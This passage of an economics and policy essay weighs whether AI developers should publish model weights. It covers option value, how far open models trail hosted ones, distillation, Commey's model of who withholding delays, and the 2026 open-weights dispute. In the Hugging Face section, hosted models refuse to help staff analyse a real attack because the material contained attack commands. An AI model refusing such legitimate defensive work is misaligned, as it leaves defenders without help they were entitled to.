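"Waiting" here means postponing any step that cannot be undone, which may require a lot of action. Sunstein notes that people who worry about irreversible climate change want governments to "act, then learn", because continuing to emit is the irreversible step. For a developer with unpublished model weights, publishing them is the irreversible step, so the same reasoning favours delaying publication.

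### A worked example

The following example is invented. Its numbers stand for benefits and harms to everyone affected, rather than the developer's profits.

A developer can release a model's weights now or one period later. Releasing now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, the release has an 80% chance of being worth +50 and a 20% chance of being worth −100. If the developer waits, it gives up the first-period benefit but learns before the second period which outcome to expect.

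| Course of action | First period | Second period (average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 30 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if safe | 0 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 40 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who compared only the first row (30) with the last (0) would publish at once. This would be a mistake, because waiting and learning is worth 40. The example compares plain averages, so the case for waiting doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

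Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value, the gain from being able to use later information, as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. If *X* is what a release would bring in the second period and E stands for the average over the possible outcomes, then in this example

quasi-option value = E(max(*X*, 0)) − max(E(*X*), 0).

In the first term, the developer learns *X* and then picks the better of releasing and not releasing. In the second, it must pick based only on the average. The difference is 40 − 20 = 20. The difference can never be negative, because the developer can always ignore what it learns. It is zero if no news could change the decision. If the bad outcome were worth +5 instead of −100, the developer would release either way and would gain nothing by finding out first.

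The cost of delay is the 10 lost in the first period. Since 20 is more than 10, waiting pays.

The gain of 20 comes only from avoiding the bad outcome (0.2 × 100). The value of the good outcome doesn't affect it, because the developer gets that value whether it releases now or waits and finds the model safe. If the good outcome were worth 5,000 and waiting still lost only 10, waiting would still be ahead by 10. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) derive the general rule for a decision model of this type, which is that going ahead now is worthwhile only if the immediate benefit is larger than the probability of the bad outcome times its size. This is a weaker argument for delaying a very promising model than it looks, because a model that would be worth 5,000 next year would presumably be very useful this year too, so waiting would lose far more than 10.

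### A correction, or an extra reason?

A positive quasi-option value doesn't show that anyone should wait, because it is different from the net benefit of waiting. In the example, quasi-option value is 20 and the net benefit of waiting is 10. If the immediate benefit rose from 10 to 25, quasi-option value would still be 20, but releasing now would be worth 45 and waiting only 40. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper to correct another economist, A. Myrick Freeman, who they said had confused the two quantities when he concluded that quasi-option value need not be positive. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that a positive value was enough to justify waiting. They wrote, in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and that people should then weigh the reduced benefits against the costs in the usual way.

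It is also easy to count quasi-option value twice. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that it is a result of a well-constructed analysis, not a separate benefit to add afterward. A developer who has compared 40 with 30 has already taken learning into account, and would be wrong to add another 20 to the value of waiting.

The opposite error is to leave out part of the value of waiting. Suppose the developer treats the decision as now or never and calculates that release is worth 30. Traeger shows that it must compare this figure with the sum of two values. One is the quasi-option value, which is 20. The other, which he calls the simple option value, is what the developer could get by releasing later even if it learned nothing, and this is also 20. The sum is 40, so the developer should wait. If it had compared 30 with the quasi-option value alone, it would have released.

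Irreversibility matters in this argument because a common way of comparing choices ignores the option to "wait and see", which makes the comparison inaccurate when a choice can't be undone. Once that option is included, the value of flexibility is already counted and gives no further reason for caution. If permanence is bad in some way that this comparison misses, as the loss of something unique might be, that needs a separate argument.

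The correction also matters only for some models. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −100, releasing now would be worth 10 + 40 − 200 = −150, and the ordinary reason against causing harm would already rule it out. Quasi-option value changes the decision when a release looks good on average but has a bad outcome that the developer could identify in time.

### When waiting stops paying

The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three requirements for waiting to have value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. In the worked example, the developer was certain to learn the truth, was the only actor who could release the model, and was sure to still have the choice later. The table below relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

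| Changed assumption | Value of waiting | Releasing now is better if |
|---|---|---|
| The developer learns the truth with probability q | 20 + 20q | q is below 0.5 |
| Another actor releases anyway, unchecked, with probability r | 40 − 20r | r is above 0.5 |
| Waiting destroys the option to release with probability s | 40 − 40s | s is above 0.25 |

In the first case, a developer that learns nothing releases in the second period, because 20 is better than 0. It has lost the early benefit without gaining any information. Delay is worthwhile only if the developer is more likely than not to learn something. "We may know more next year" is therefore too weak a reason, and a developer should be able to name the test or trial it is waiting for.

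The value of waiting also depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose it catches 90 percent of dangerous models but also rejects a fifth of the safe ones. Safe models that pass add 0.8 × 0.8 × 50 = 32, and dangerous ones that pass subtract 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2. Waiting is then worth 30, the same as immediate release. It loses its advantage mostly because the safe models that fail the test are never released.

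In the second case, a competitor publishes an equivalent model in the second period without checking it. The public then faces the same gamble, worth 20 on average, and has also lost the early benefit. If the competitor had run the same checks and acted on them, its presence would not reduce the value of waiting. The probability may also differ between groups of users, because withholding delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

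In the third case, the developer goes bankrupt, loses the weights or misses the moment when the model would have been useful. The limit is lower here because the developer loses the whole 40, not only the 20 that came from learning. The limit also falls as the good outcome becomes more valuable, whereas the size of that outcome makes no difference when the developer is sure of a second chance. If the good outcome were worth 500, waiting would be worth 400 and releasing now 390, so a 2.5 percent chance of losing the option would cancel the advantage of waiting.

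Several small doubts can together make waiting the worse choice, even if none would do so alone. Suppose the probability of learning the truth is 0.8 and the probability of an unchecked release by someone else is 0.4. Each is within its limit, so either one alone would still favor waiting. Together, they reduce the value of waiting to 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 36 = 29.6, slightly less than 30.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that waiting can be worthwhile even without learning, if the action will do more good later. Suppose governments use the delay to improve their defences, so that the bad outcome improves from −100 to −50. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30 even if the developer learns nothing, which equals the value of releasing now. This gain depends on somebody building the defences.

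### Epstein on choices of degree

Publishing a set of weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that for such choices the prospect of better information never strengthens the case for the irreversible option. Learning more later doesn't change the average result for someone who has already committed, while someone who has waited does at least as well with more information as with less.

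Many decisions about AI are matters of degree, such as how much a government spends on defences this year. Epstein modelled decisions of degree using a person who makes a first choice, receives a signal, makes a second choice and then learns the truth. He asked how the first choice should change if the signal becomes more informative, meaning that no one would be worse off using the new signal instead of the old one.

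Whether more information later favours keeping more back at the start depends on how the gain from keeping back a little more varies with what the person later believes. If the gain is a convex function of those beliefs (a curve that bends upwards, so that its average over spread-out beliefs is at least its value at the average belief), more information favours keeping more back. If the function is concave (bending downwards), more information favours keeping less back. If it is neither, the effect can go either way.

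In one of Epstein's examples, which follows the usual intuition, a planner can turn farmland into highways but not highways back into farmland. The more the planner expects to learn about the future value of each, the less land they should pave now. Even here, being able to tell two reports apart makes no difference to how much they should pave now if they would keep all the remaining farmland after either one.

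In another example, expecting to learn more doesn't always favor keeping options open. A person divides their wealth between spending now and saving, and will learn more about the return on savings before deciding how much to save in the next period. Because spending is irreversible, they have a reason to save more now and keep their options open. But better information will also let them invest more wisely, which gives them a reason to worry less about the future and spend more today. Which effect is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. When the person expects more information, they save less if this measure is above 1, more if it is below 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

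A government that sets money aside for defences against misuse of AI might reason in the same way. If it expects to find out next year which defences work, each pound it saves will do more good, so it may decide to save less. It would then have less money to respond with because it expected to learn.

Later work suggests that such exceptions are limited. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists generally recognise, and that it fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. Epstein's result is therefore a weak argument for publishing model weights immediately, though it does show that uncertainty doesn't always favour the more flexible of two budgets or policies.

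### When precaution is irreversible too

Precautions can also use up resources that nobody can recover. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examines this problem for pollutants that build up over time, such as greenhouse gases. People who expect to learn more about the damage have reasons to keep their options open, but these reasons favour opposite policies. They have a reason to emit less now, in case the damage proves serious and permanent, and a reason to invest less in pollution-control equipment, in case the damage proves slight and the equipment useless.

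The same conflict arises over AI. A government could require data centres to find out which models their customers run, but it could not recover the cost of the inspection system if open-weight models turned out to be mostly harmless. It might therefore prefer to wait before building one. Developers who consider that a release cannot be undone would want to wait before publishing their models. Both can wait if withholding the models costs little, but not if it requires the inspection system.

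In the worked example, suppose that keeping the weights secure for one period costs 6, none of it recoverable. Waiting is then worth 34, which is still more than immediate release. If security costs 12, waiting is worth 28 and the developer should release the weights immediately. Like the money spent on security, the benefit lost in the first period can't be recovered.

Whether unrecoverable spending or the irreversible release of a model matters more depends on what the model can do. Spending is easier to limit because a government can decide in advance how much it is willing to waste, but nobody can cap the damage from a released model. That favours caution for the most dangerous capabilities, though for a translation model the wasted money could easily be the larger loss.

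### When only use provides the information

So far, the developer has learned by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, because the information doesn't come from the irreversible act. They contrast it with dependent learning, where people can find out the consequences only by going ahead.

The conclusion can reverse if only a release could show whether the model in the example is safe. Waiting would then teach the developer nothing and would be worth 20, against 30 for releasing now. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the usual preference for flexibility can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces information, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

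Gans (2025) applies the idea to AI in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. He argues that if regulators learn about harms from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before a product is released.

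Gans is convincing about these examples, because no laboratory test could show how a million pupils will use a chatbot. But his case is stronger when people can reverse adoption, and with published weights they mostly can't. If a developer discovers that a model is dangerous after releasing it, the discovery can still improve defences and inform decisions about the next model, but the public already faces the risk. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, had himself recommended small-scale experiments that would identify harms while people could still limit the damage.

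Fisher and Hanemann suggest asking whether the information can be obtained only through use and, if so, how much use is needed. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast, but a few exploratory wells are enough. Biologists, however, can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without felling the forest. Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental questions are like the forest case, because the main uncertainty is about the value of what would be lost.

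Only some questions about AI require widespread use to answer. Hong and colleagues ran a controlled trial to measure whether models helped novices with laboratory work, without giving anyone the weights. The effects on schools and jobs do require widespread use, but a hosted model can provide that while its developer remains able to switch it off. Hosting is thus the closest equivalent to an exploratory well. Suppose that it provides 6 of the first period's 10 units of benefit and reveals the truth with probability q. It is then worth 26 + 20q, which is more than immediate release when q is above 0.2. A hosted trial can therefore be worthwhile even if it is much less informative than a delay without any users would need to be, because it gives up only 4 units of benefit instead of all 10.

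Testing before an open release can't reveal everything strangers will do with weights they can modify in private. Testers can try to remove a model's safeguards and retrain it for harmful tasks, but they are fewer than the people who would use the released weights, and they may be less inventive. A developer might learn some of the rest by releasing the weights of a smaller model first. How much this helps depends on whether people use large and small models in similar ways. If releasing the smaller model provides nearly all the information, there is little reason to start with the larger one.

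In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider how fast whole industries should adopt a technology while society learns about its risks. They find that adoption should be gradual and should typically speed up over time. If the damage could be large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption. They also find that firms won't adopt at the best pace on their own if others bear part of the damage. But gradual adoption requires someone who can control the pace. Regulators can ask a hosting company to admit users in stages, but once a model's weights are public, it spreads as fast as people choose to download it.

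### When one generation waits and another chooses

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the same authority gives up the early benefit by waiting and later uses the information. If the two periods are a generation apart, the people who give up the 10 may be dead before anyone gains from it. The total benefit is still 40 for waiting and 30 for releasing, but the people who have to wait get 0 instead of 10, and later people can't compensate them.

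Whether they should wait then depends on how much weight they give to their successors. If a benefit to later people counts w times as much as the same benefit now, releasing is worth 10 + 20w and waiting is worth 40w, so waiting is better only if w is above 0.5. Economics can't determine what w should be, but people who give later generations less than half the weight they give themselves would release the model in this example, even if they understood quasi-option value.

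The formula also assumes that whoever learns the truth shares the first developer's goals. Under that assumption, quasi-option value can't be negative, because a person can ignore unhelpful news. But a developer can't make its successors ignore what they learn. If they discover that the model would make an excellent weapon and release it for that reason, their learning has made things worse by the developer's standards.

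Even successors with the same aims may not act on what they learn. If they release the model without looking at the test results, the effect is the same as if an unchecked competitor had released it, and waiting is no longer the better choice once the chance of this exceeds 0.5. If they keep the model locked away whatever the results, perhaps out of habit or because secrecy benefits them, the option to release it is effectively lost, and the threshold falls to 0.25. Whether later people would use the information well is a separate question.

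The losses from delay also add up over a long wait. If each period of delay means a loss of 10 and the truth takes three periods to emerge, waiting loses 30 to avoid an expected loss of 20. The chance of losing the option grows too. If a company has a 1 percent chance each year of losing the weights or going out of business without a successor, the chance that this happens within thirty years is about 26 percent, which alone is more than the example allows.

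The economic case for waiting is strongest when specific information will arrive soon and the people who wait will still be there to use it. A six-month delay to finish a safety trial fits this description well. Keeping a model closed for a century so that people in 2126 can decide about it would need a different justification, because the losses from delay would grow every year and people would probably have learned most of what they could about the model long before then.

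## What one release changes when others will follow

While a developer holds a model back to learn more about it, someone else may publish an equivalent. In the two-period example, waiting was no longer worthwhile once the chance of this exceeded one half. The same possibility casts doubt on the claim that a release takes choices away from later generations. If an equally capable open-weight model will appear in four months whatever the developer does, publishing today only brings the loss of choice forward by four months, and anyone born in 2080 inherits much the same world either way. The strength of this objection depends on how soon a substitute would appear and whether it would appear without the developer's help.

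### How far open models trail

Researchers measure the lag by finding the first hosted model that scored as well as a given open-weight model on a set of tests, then counting the time between the two releases. In May, Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

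The lag varies widely between releases. Using a different index, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was the leading open-weight model but was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

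Open models are further behind at cyberattacks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared them with hosted models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched hosted models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI has few such simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. The gap in 2025 had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind.

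In late November several news outlets reported that the gap was about to widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put it at up to nine months. This is a projection of what could happen if American restrictions slow Chinese developers, and nobody has measured such a gap. The article also seems to apply Barry's result about cyberattacks to ability in general. Less than a week later, Raschka put the best Chinese model about three months behind, although restrictions that had just taken effect could hardly have slowed a model that was already out.

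These estimates of the lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached a given score with private models before they released anything. However, AISI may have slightly underrated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Most of the evidence is consistent with a lag of between two months and a year.

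How much a particular release changes depends on what people can already download, which the average lag doesn't show. When Amazon published Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026, the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for 27 days. Judging by those scores, Ergo gave hardly anyone new abilities, except perhaps firms that avoid Chinese models. If Anthropic had published the weights of its best hosted model that day, other developers might have needed months to match it.

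### Routes to a substitute

Someone who cannot get a withheld model can try to develop an equivalent independently, as academics did with GCHQ's cryptography. This is the slowest route for a model that costs billions to train. Theft would be quicker and yield an exact copy, though as of the end of 2025 experts knew of no confirmed theft of model weights. They can also wait for a foreign company to publish something comparable, which requires no skill.

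The remaining route is distillation, training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek used it to pass R1's reasoning on to its own smaller models, but a company can also do it to a rival's hosted model by asking enough questions, so hosting doesn't fully contain a capability. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

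Hosting companies can apparently slow this down. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, was late partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if the new American rule on remote access to chips cuts off all its overseas computing. Both claims come from unnamed sources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested, in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), that blocking distillation hampers the refinement of existing models fairly soon, while a chip shortage hampers the long initial training runs behind the next generation.

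Distillation may also produce only a partial substitute. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, though K3 is close to the leaders on general tests. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on Claude's answers, which would have contained little about advanced attacks because Anthropic's filters block questions about them. This explanation assumes that Moonshot distilled Claude, which Moonshot denies. Whatever the cause, K3 was a good substitute for the leading models in ordinary programming but a poor one for breaking into Chrome.

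### Whom withholding delays

If substitutes exist, withholding a model delays people by different amounts. Commey built a mathematical model of this. A laboratory already has an AI model that people could use for attack or defence, and it chooses among four policies:

- controlled access, in which users reach the model through the laboratory's servers;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the public gets the weights later;
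- immediate release of the weights with default safeguards;
- immediate release with minimal restrictions.

Three groups use whatever models they can get. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, have the means to pursue a substitute for a model they can't get. Opportunistic adversaries misuse a model mainly when it is easy to get. Defenders are the many scattered people who maintain software and protect organisations, often with little money.

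Commey assumes that each group's waiting time for a substitute is exponentially distributed, so the chance of finding one in the next week is the same however long the group has already waited. If the rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 (an average wait of about 1.05 years) and defenders have a rate of 0.70 (about 1.43 years).

Under this assumption, the rates of separate routes add up. Suppose an adversary would take an average of four years to develop a substitute, ten to steal one and two to distil one, and would wait an average of one year for a foreign release. The rates are 0.25, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 per year, which sum to 1.85, so the average wait is about six and a half months. Stopping distillation completely would lengthen the wait only to about nine months. In practice, stopping it might delay the adversary longer, because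 the foreign developer may also have been relying on distillation.

To compare the groups, Commey counts the years for which each has access, giving later years less weight. If ρ is the discount rate, access from time *T* onward is worth e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ today. Averaging this over all the possible waiting times gives

discounted access = (1/ρ) × ∫ λe^(−λ*t*) e^(−ρ*t*) d*t* = (1/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The last fraction equals 1 − ρ/(λ + ρ), which always rises when λ rises. So when the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries have more discounted access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster.

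In the baseline, where ρ is 0.35, adversaries have 2.09 discounted years of access under restriction and defenders have 1.90. With immediate release, both would have 1/0.35, or 2.86. Restriction is meant to protect defenders, but it reduces their access by 0.95 discounted years, compared with 0.77 for adversaries.

This doesn't show that the laboratory should release the model. Delaying an adversary by nine months may prevent far more harm than delaying a defender by a year. The result also leaves out the opportunists. After one year of withholding, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λ), or 39 percent for the adversaries and 50 percent for the defenders. For opportunists, whose rate is close to zero, it is nearly 100 percent, so they gain the most new access from a release. Defenders may also find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples, the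 defenders' rate is 1.5 and the adversaries' is 0.2, and after a year a release gives the adversaries about 3.7 times as much new capability as it gives the defenders.

### A head start for defenders

The defender-first window is an attempt to help defenders without helping anyone else for a while. It works only if the selected defenders have protection in place before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let *m* be the rate at which defenders finish this work, *s* the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that the defenders finish at time *t*, while the adversaries still have nothing, is proportional to *m*e^(−*mt*) × e^(−*st*). Adding this up from zero to τ gives

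chance of a head start = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders would win a race with no deadline. The second lowers that chance to account for the window closing. With the baseline values (*m* = 2.5, *s* = 0.95) and a window of 1.72 years, the chance is about 72 percent. If defenders are slow (*m* = 0.5) and adversaries fast (*s* = 4), it is only 11 percent, whether the window lasts one year or never closes.

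With the measured average lag of four months, *s* in this formula is 3, and the defenders' chance cannot exceed 2.5/5.5, or about 45 percent. This limit assumes that the time a given adversary needs equals the lag between two release dates, but Commey warns that the two are different. A criminal group may lack the machines to run Kimi K3, for instance, while a state agency may obtain a comparable model before anybody publishes one.

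The full comparison also accounts for the benefits of each policy, misuse by opportunists, friction from safeguards, and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Commey calculated welfare for one baseline, then repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of the 2,048 settings in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window (1.72 years in the baseline) | −1.067 | 31.3% |
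| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Only the differences between the welfare figures matter. The first two policies have similar figures, and the best window is near the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so he advises against treating its length as a recommendation. All the baseline values are illustrative assumptions.

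The percentages describe the settings that Commey chose to try and, in his words, "carry no probability or confidence interpretation". Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of the settings when he narrowed the ranges of the inputs, and in 32.3 percent, almost level with safeguarded open weights, when he widened them. The calculation is more useful for finding out which inputs matter. The benefits of access and the risks of relying on a single provider affected the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution did.

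### What the discount rate leaves out

With a discount rate of 0.35 a year, a harm *t* years away has a weight of e^(−0.35*t*), which is about 0.0000275 at thirty years. A disaster that killed a million people then would count about as much as one that killed 28 people today. In the two-period example, release was the better choice whenever later people counted for less than half as much as present ones, and the weight here is far below half.

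A discount rate as high as 0.35 would make sense for a particular model's weights if the model had about a 30 percent chance of becoming irrelevant each year. That reasoning doesn't apply to the capability, which spreads further as better models replace old ones. At a rate of 0.01, the same harm would have a weight of 0.74.

The comparison therefore accounts for later generations almost entirely through the one-time penalty for irreversibility. Commey sets this penalty at 0.38 for safeguarded open weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted ones and zero for controlled access. He doesn't derive these numbers from possible effects on later people, and he says the analysis takes the social value of catastrophic outcomes as an input.

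The ranking is sensitive to that input. In the baseline, safeguarded open weights beat controlled access by 0.347, and each unit added to their one-time cost lowers their welfare by one unit. If the cost were above about 0.73 instead of 0.38, controlled access would be better. Above about 1.1, controlled access would also beat the 1.72-year window. Commey tests costs up to 0.65 in his main set of 2,048 settings and up to 0.90 in his widest. Someone who thought the permanent loss was three times as bad as he assumed would reach the opposite conclusion, and nothing in the calculation could show that they were wrong. Nor can the calculation show how bad the permanent losses from withholding would be, such as an entrenched lead. Commey varies that cost between settings but assumes it is zero in the baseline.

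Lowering the discount rate alone would not fix this. Commey considers a case in which a hostile state already has a substitute. If release then brings a net gain of *B* every year and an extra one-time loss of *I*, it is better than withholding when *B*/ρ is greater than *I*, where ρ is the discount rate. Suppose that *B* is 0.1 and *I* is 0.5. At a rate of 0.35, the gain is worth 0.29 and the laboratory should withhold. At 0.01, it is worth 10 and the laboratory should release. The lower rate strengthens the case for release only because the benefits now accumulate for a century while the irreversible loss stays fixed, so anyone who lowers the rate also has to recalculate the loss.

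A more basic limit is that Commey assumes withholding can only postpone adversaries' and defenders' access to a capability. The waiting times are exponential with rates above zero, so every wait eventually ends. In the baseline, the chance that either group would still lack a substitute after thirty years of withholding is less than one in a billion. This assumption is reasonable for a study of the next few years, but the argument for special caution concerns capabilities that people might keep rare for good. The formula cannot show whether any exist, because that depends on evidence about particular capabilities.

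### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The American dispute over open weights in July 2026 was largely about which groups gain from access. Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 24 July a group of companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter Microsoft had organised. It had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

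The signatories argued that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe, because outsiders can breach it and it can fail without anyone outside the company noticing. If a country relies on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards. The letter also defended distillation as a common and legitimate way to improve models, and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation.

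Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied three days later on the company's website. He denied ever having supported a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do little to stop the criminals he worried about, who seldom operate as legitimate businesses. He most feared that an authoritarian government would overtake the United States in AI, perhaps with a model it trained in secret and never published. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

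Amodei rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to get, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

Both sides had money at stake. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, which depends on hosted models. Nvidia, a prominent signatory, sells the chips that people use to run open models.

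In computer security, recent events support both sides. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that same month, its staff asked hosted models to help analyse the attack. Commey recounts that the models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who says in reply that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

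The Hugging Face case shows that defenders sometimes need a model's weights, but it doesn't show that everyone else must have them too. Commey suggests that emergency responders could keep a vetted model on their own machines without anyone publishing it. This would still leave out small organisations that nobody thinks to vet, which are the defenders the signatories have most reason to mention.

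Amodei's biological example is harder to answer, but it also shows a weakness in delay. Suppose defences take three years on average and adversaries take one to find a substitute. By the window formula, the defences come first at most 25 percent of the time, however long one laboratory withholds its model. If adversaries needed ten years, that limit would rise to 77 percent. So withholding a dangerous biological model does much good only if other developers withhold theirs too.

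### "It was coming anyway"

A developer that publishes a dangerous model can say that someone else would soon have published one like it. Suppose this is true and the wait would have been exactly four months. The release then brings both the harm and the benefits forward by four months. That much harm may still be serious. On Greenblatt's estimate that open models able to help with biological weapons would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year, four months comes to about 33,000 deaths. A developer that counts decades of benefit to science from its release, but only a few months of harm, is comparing the benefits with a world where nobody publishes such a model and the harm with one where somebody else soon does.

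The defence also requires the other model to match the capability at issue. In July 2026 a company could have said that an open model with general ability similar to a leading hosted model's was already on its way. That defence would not have covered the ability to take over a browser, which Kimi K3 lacked.

The other model must also be coming whether or not the first is released. Once the weights of a leading model are public, rivals can train on its answers with no filter or ban to stop them, and can start their own work from a better base. A developer that had been holding back may see no reason to continue. A release can therefore bring the next one forward. The delays at Z.ai, if the reports are accurate, suggest that followers depend on what the leaders make available.

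The defence that a capability would have spread anyway is weakest when every developer uses it. Suppose five developers each have a model that could guide a trained biologist through making a virus more contagious. All five would prefer that nobody published such a model, but each expects one of the others to do so within months, concludes that its own restraint would achieve nothing, and goes ahead. Each can truthfully say afterwards that the capability would have spread without its release, but it would not have spread if all five had rejected this reasoning. Although each release alone took very little from later people's choices, together they removed the option of a world without the capability.

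The defence can be valid. If a sixth developer will publish for reasons of its own, such as attracting customers or embarrassing a rival, the restraint of the other five only delays the release. The more developers there are, the likelier it is that one of them is like this. Moonshot's reason for publishing Kimi K3, for example, was not that it expected Anthropic to publish Claude. A developer that relies on the defence should therefore be able to say who would release an equivalent model even if everyone else held back, and roughly when. Merely expecting that somebody will is not enough, because the other developers may be planning to release only because they expect this one to.

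## What later generations are owed

If a developer releases a model that nobody else would have released, and this takes a choice away from people born decades later, the developer hasn't necessarily treated them badly. Nobody alive today can attend the first performance of a Mozart opera, for example, and this wrongs no one. The argument for special caution therefore also needs the premise that later people have a claim to the options that diffusion removes.

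The claim also has to supply a reason beyond the ordinary ones. A developer who counts expected harm already counts deaths in 2080, and one who compares its choices properly also counts the economic value of flexibility. To isolate what permanence might add, imagine two models with equal benefits, each of which would cause 1,000 deaths on average. One is a hosted model that does all its harm within five years, after which its developer switches it off. The other is an open-weight model that nobody can stop and that causes ten deaths a year for a century. If a death counts equally whenever it happens, expected harm gives no reason to prefer either model, but a special reason against permanence would have to favour the hosted one.

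### A duty to conserve options

The international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss proposed a duty of this kind in her 1989 book *In Fairness to Future Generations* and restated the theory in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (2008). Like Rawls, she asks what people would want if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. She thinks they would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as every other generation does, and to be able to use it. From this she derives duties to conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources (she calls this the conservation of options), their quality, and fair access to them.

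United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity* distinguishes options from quality using the example of a trust fund that holds shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If the trustee moves everything into one oil company, the fund may be worth as much as before, but it is much less diverse. A generation could therefore leave its successors equally rich and still breach the duty to preserve options. The argument for special caution seems to need this kind of complaint, which concerns lost options rather than lost welfare. But Brown Weiss values diversity partly because it helps people survive shocks, and a full calculation of expected harm would include that benefit.

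The duty is also less strict than its name suggests. Any investment closes off some alternatives (land under solar panels can't grow crops), so she asks only that people maintain diversity "on balance". New technology counts in their favour if it provides substitutes for what they use up, and a translation model easily meets that condition.

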